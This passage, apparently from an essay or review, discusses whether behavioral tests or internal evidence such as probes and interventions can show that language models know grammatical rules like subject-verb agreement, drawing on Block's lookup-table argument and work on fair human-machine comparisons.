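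Critics reply that the same score can mean different things for people and models. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, warn of "unlicensed generalizations", in which researchers assume that if a task indicates an ability in people, it indicates the same ability in models. They also warn of double standards, an accusation both sides make. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving human tests to AI systems, also questions whether a test always measures the same trait in both.

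This reply has some force, because we already know a good deal about which abilities go together in people, so we can learn a lot about a speaker from a handful of agreement sentences. We know less about models, so wanting more evidence from them need not be a double standard. This is a reason to run more varied behavioral tests, but it doesn't show that any of the evidence has to come from inside the model.

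One critic's position implies that behavior is better evidence in models than in people. Hu and Levy quote Roni Katzir's view that the behavior of language models "directly reflects their competence". They take this to mean that a model always computes the same next-word probabilities for a given text, and that extra time can't help it recover from an error as it can help a person. If so, nobody can excuse a model's failures as slips or dismiss its successes as mere performance.

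### Ruling out rivals one at a time

In a well-designed test, a rival explanation predicts the wrong answer. Futrell and Mahowald tested GPT-2 on sentences based on Marvin and Linzen's. The model always preferred the plural verb after a plural subject, but it preferred the singular verb after only 79% of singular subjects. It might have failed to register the number of some singular subjects, or it might have favored plural verbs in general. Comparing the probability of the same verb after different subjects cancels any such general preference. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject in 95% of cases. These results showed, without any inspection of activations, that GPT-2 had registered the subject's number almost every time.

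Researchers can also control a model's training data. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The text included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "the key to the cabinets is on the table". It therefore fitted a rule that verbs agree with their subject and a rule that they agree with the nearest noun equally well. The trained models still preferred "is" to "are" after "the key to the cabinets", a pattern they couldn't have copied from similar sentences in the text. A program that always made the verb agree with the first noun would also get this example right, so the test needs other sentences to rule out that shortcut.

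Behavioral tests can also expose a weakness that high accuracy hides. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed. The researchers also used the models' outputs to reconstruct a street map, which was full of impossible streets.

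### What can be learned from text

Behavior alone can settle some claims. If a linguist says that no program can learn a certain distinction from text alone, a single program that does so proves the linguist wrong, however it works internally. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 article by Everaert and colleagues, who held that without certain built-in formal structures, statistical approaches could not separate "how many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "how many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Researchers can test this claim directly with a suitable set of sentence pairs.

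It is harder to say what a success implies about human learning. Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, objects to treating networks as blank slates whose success would show that children need no innate grammar. Baroni's main evidence is an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained networks on just four examples:

| Input | Output |
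|---|---|
| aabaa | b |
| bbabb | a |
| aaaaa | a |
| bbbbb | b |

In the training examples, the output could be either the middle letter of the input or its third letter. The researchers then tested the networks on longer inputs such as "aaabaaa", where the middle letter is "b" and the third is "a". Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly favored the middle letter. LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which process text through short sliding windows, strongly favored the third. Since all four had the same training data, their different preferences must come from how they are built and trained.

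A network that learns agreement therefore shows that text is enough for a learner with that network's preferences, but not that it is enough for every learner or that a child could manage with far less of it. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) suggest a more limited use for models. They treat them as stand-ins for theories in which people begin learning with relatively little knowledge specific to language, and ask whether such a theory could explain how someone acquires a given pattern from a given body of text. This question is also about the outcome, but the answer depends on how closely the model resembles the theory.

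### Many procedures fit the same tests

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's longer input distinguishes between two rules, but other rules remain possible. A program could copy the middle letter of inputs with up to seven letters and the third letter of anything longer. This program would fit all four training examples and the new one. Similarly, a model could make the verb agree with the subject when at most ten words separate them, and with the nearest noun otherwise. It would score 100% on any agreement test that stopped at ten words. Researchers could add sentences with eleven, but a model with a limit of twelve would pass those too. However many tests a model passes, infinitely many other procedures would also pass them.

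The usual reply is that this is true of all science, including the study of people. As Futrell and Mahowald say about learning, any data are compatible with many hypotheses, so choosing one takes more than fit to the data. Researchers can ignore far-fetched hypotheses, such as English speakers using a different agreement rule on Tuesdays, and only have to rule out those that someone has reason to take seriously.

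Those rivals are harder to identify with models. Even a contrived-sounding rule that changes with distance roughly describes how Linzen and Leonard's networks behaved when the effect of "that" faded over a few words. Internal evidence can help by showing which procedures a network can carry out, but the problem remains because researchers also test a mechanism on a limited number of sentences. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b worked on several sentence types and then failed when they added an adverb.

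Futrell and Mahowald give a reason to think that harder tests leave fewer rival explanations. They cite the "Contravariance Principle" of Cao and Yamins, which holds that a problem with many competing demands has few solutions, so different systems that solve it are likely to do so in similar ways. There are dozens of ways to sort a list of numbers, but perhaps only a few to use a whole language. If this is right, success across many difficult constructions is better evidence about the underlying process than a nearly perfect score on one easy one. Agreement in ordinary text is closer to sorting, since the sequence of nouns alone was enough to get about 95% of the cases right in the 2016 study.

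### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a stronger argument for examining a system's internal mechanisms, because his argument doesn't depend on having too few tests. He argued against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. On this view, a complete list of what a system would say in every possible conversation would settle whether it is intelligent.

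Block describes a machine that meets this definition:

1. There are finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. A large team of programmers selects all the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores these conversations.
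4. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, picks one and types the fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine would always have a reply during the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies comes from its programmers. Whether behavior is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

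Block anticipated the objection that his argument just gives "intelligent" a new meaning, and answered with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but once we learn the method, we no longer take them as evidence that Jones is a genius. Block also denied that the argument favors creatures built like us. It excludes one kind of process but doesn't require any particular alternative, so Martians who behave as we do could be intelligent even if their minds work very differently.

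A similar machine for grammar would store the right verb form for every sentence beginning up to some length. It would pass every agreement test within that length without using the structure of the sentence. Correct behavior, even in every possible case, therefore doesn't logically guarantee that a model uses structure.

No real model can be such a machine, because the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one string in 10¹⁵ were a possible sentence beginning, the table would need 10²⁵ entries, while a model with a trillion parameters stores only 10¹² numbers. Models also choose the right verb in nonsense sentences that nobody had written before the experiment. Block exempts machines with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, whose intelligence would be their own even though people built them.

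A smaller table is a more realistic worry. Suppose a program sorts words into 20 categories, such as "singular noun" and "preposition", and stores a verb form for each sequence of categories. There are 64 million sequences of six categories, which a large model could store. The program would handle unseen sentences and nonsense as long as it could categorize the words. But each additional word multiplies the number of entries by 20, so covering sentence beginnings of 20 words would take about 10²⁶ entries. To need fewer entries, the program would have to use regularities in how words form phrases, and the more it used them, the less it would resemble a table.

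For models that handle long, unfamiliar sentences, then, the table argument is really a worry about shortcuts. Behavioral tests can expose shortcuts one by one, though by definition no test could expose Block's machine. The argument also lacks a criterion for distinguishing a table from a grammar. Block writes that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

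### Failures nobody has looked for

A more practical reason to look inside a model is that researchers can use a known mechanism to decide what to test next. Baroni argues that a good linguistic theory should both fit the known facts and predict patterns nobody has examined. Most studies of networks instead check whether a trained model has captured something linguists already knew, such as ordinary English agreement. In the work on nested sentences, however, Lakretz and colleagues used the LSTM's limited storage to predict which verb it would get wrong. Researchers can also base such predictions on behavior, but knowing the mechanism makes them more specific.

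Futrell and Mahowald imagine an ideal case in which researchers find a single neuron in a language model that is positive whenever one word c-commands another and negative otherwise. C-command is a relation between positions in a sentence's tree, and linguists use it to state many rules, including agreement. The finding would suggest that c-command is useful for predicting English, that a network can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language, and that a system of simple connected units, such as a brain, could represent it. A perfect test score would not show this, because the model might have reached it without c-command.

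They add that no real experiment would give such a clean result, and that failing to find the neuron would be hard to interpret. The researchers might have used the wrong method, people might need c-command while models do without it, or neither might need it.

Van Duijn and colleagues consider interventions the strongest evidence for claims about what a model can do, but note that interventions require access to the model's weights, which restricts most research to small models and narrow tasks. Outside researchers can study only the behavior of closed commercial models.

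### Tests designed for people

Some critics think that linguistic tests can't show competence in a model. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that linguists designed these tests to investigate human competence, whereas models learn language differently and don't have competence in the human sense. They compare people and models to birds and airplanes, which both fly but by fundamentally different means. In their view, tests can usefully measure a model's performance, but researchers should not draw the same conclusions about competence as they would for a person.

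The comparison between birds and airplanes is a good warning against assuming that similar outputs come from similar processes. But airplanes do fly, and the same aerodynamics explains how both stay up. We have to examine how two systems work to know whether they differ at the level that matters. A different history of learning makes a different mechanism likely but doesn't show what it is. The argument therefore supports the use of internal evidence as much as it weakens the case for behavioral tests.

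Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, is more optimistic about tests, provided they are fair to both sides. Firestone takes the idea from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently have some knowledge that their clumsiness hides. A fair test can also confirm a difference in capacity. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

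Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, drawn mainly from research on image recognition:

- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "school bus", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Gulordava and colleagues did something similar for grammar when they showed Italian speakers only the words before the verb.
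- **Give the machine people's limits.** Hu and Levy mention a 2022 study in which researchers degraded a language model's representation of the preceding words. The model then reproduced human behavior on complex nested sentences.
- **Adapt the task to each.** Researchers can compare a model's probabilities and ask people for judgments, though critics dispute whether this is fair.

Differences in input also matter. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss why language models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

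These precautions make a test fair, so a failure is better evidence that a model lacks an ability. A success can still come from a shortcut, though, and Firestone acknowledges that people and machines can perform alike for different reasons.

### Interventions are behavioral tests too

Researchers score an intervention by the change in a model's output, so any flaw in the test sentences affects the intervention as well. Suppose researchers look for neurons that carry the subject's number by changing "key" to "keys" in "the key to the cabinets". The subject is also the first noun, so a neuron that tracks the first noun's number would affect the verb in the same way as one that tracks the subject's. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences like "the toys that the boy likes", where the subject of "likes" is not the first noun, just as they would in a behavioral test.

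Probes have the same problem. He, Nie and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* that ordinary tests often reflect statistical rules and may misrepresent a model's true competence. They propose examining each layer's activations instead, but they do so by applying probes to minimal pairs. If the sentences in each pair also differ in, for example, word frequency, a probe can learn that difference as easily as a behavioral score can reflect it.

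A mechanism must also affect behavior to explain agreement. If researchers disable a supposed mechanism along with all its backups and the model still produces the same verbs, the mechanism does not determine which verbs the model produces.

Agarwal and colleagues call behavioral tests the gold standard, but several other researchers want to combine behavioral and internal evidence. Millière thinks it may be premature to dismiss models as capturing only performance. He argues that experiments on models can constrain theories of how people acquire language and what they know about it, if researchers control what a model learns from and then intervene on its internal states.

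Baroni proposes that linguists treat a trained network as a grammar, since it predicts which sentences speakers will accept, and an untrained one as a theory of which grammars are possible. Linguists would then test the theory against acceptability judgments, but Baroni says one obstacle is that the networks' mechanisms are poorly understood. Another is that researchers switch between types of network for reasons unrelated to language. Of the 13 relevant papers at the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop, 12 studied LSTMs. All nine in 2020 studied Transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. This may partly explain why, by May 2021, only 6 of the 514 citations of the 2016 agreement study came from theoretical linguistics.

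Futrell and Mahowald consider interventions especially promising, but they don't think that grammatical structure has to correspond to a tidy mechanism. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens use atomic physics to predict that a clump of atoms will move toward a coffee shop. The prediction is right, but the aliens have missed the simpler explanation that a person wants coffee. Similarly, someone with a complete account of a model's neurons might predict every verb without referring to subjects, but "the verb agrees with its subject" would still be a true and much more useful description.

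### What the sides mean by knowledge

If researchers knew which verb a model would choose in every sentence and what each of its units did, they could settle whether the model follows the agreement rule in constructions nobody has tested, and whether it finds the subject or relies on a list of cues. They would still disagree about what to call knowledge.

Some writers think that knowing a language is being able to use it. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote in 1976 that if a Martian or a robot could behave as speakers of a human language do, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) similarly argues that a system that reliably succeeds at reasoning at human level, without memorization or other confounds, should count as competent even if it reasons in a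 different way.

Callegari and Simonsen, by contrast, hold that models lack competence in the human sense, however well they perform. People holding the first view and people holding this one could agree with Lappin that models match or exceed humans on grammatical agreement while processing language in strikingly different ways, and still disagree about whether the models know the rule. No experiment could settle this, because they already agree on the facts.

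Researchers also disagree about what people know. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that critics expect models to show knowledge of "deep structure", which the critics' own theories require. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, question the assumption that generalizing to new sentences requires symbolic rules. They think that people combine flexible constructions that depend on context and on one another. If they are right, a researcher who finds no neat agreement rule inside a model has not yet found a difference between the model and a person. Settling the factual part of this dispute requires evidence from people as well as models.

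The two views of knowledge are closer in practice than they sound. People who define competence as reliable success usually add that the success must not come from memorization or a confound, which is a condition on the process behind the behavior. Defining competence by the process instead requires saying which processes qualify, and Block could name only one that doesn't.
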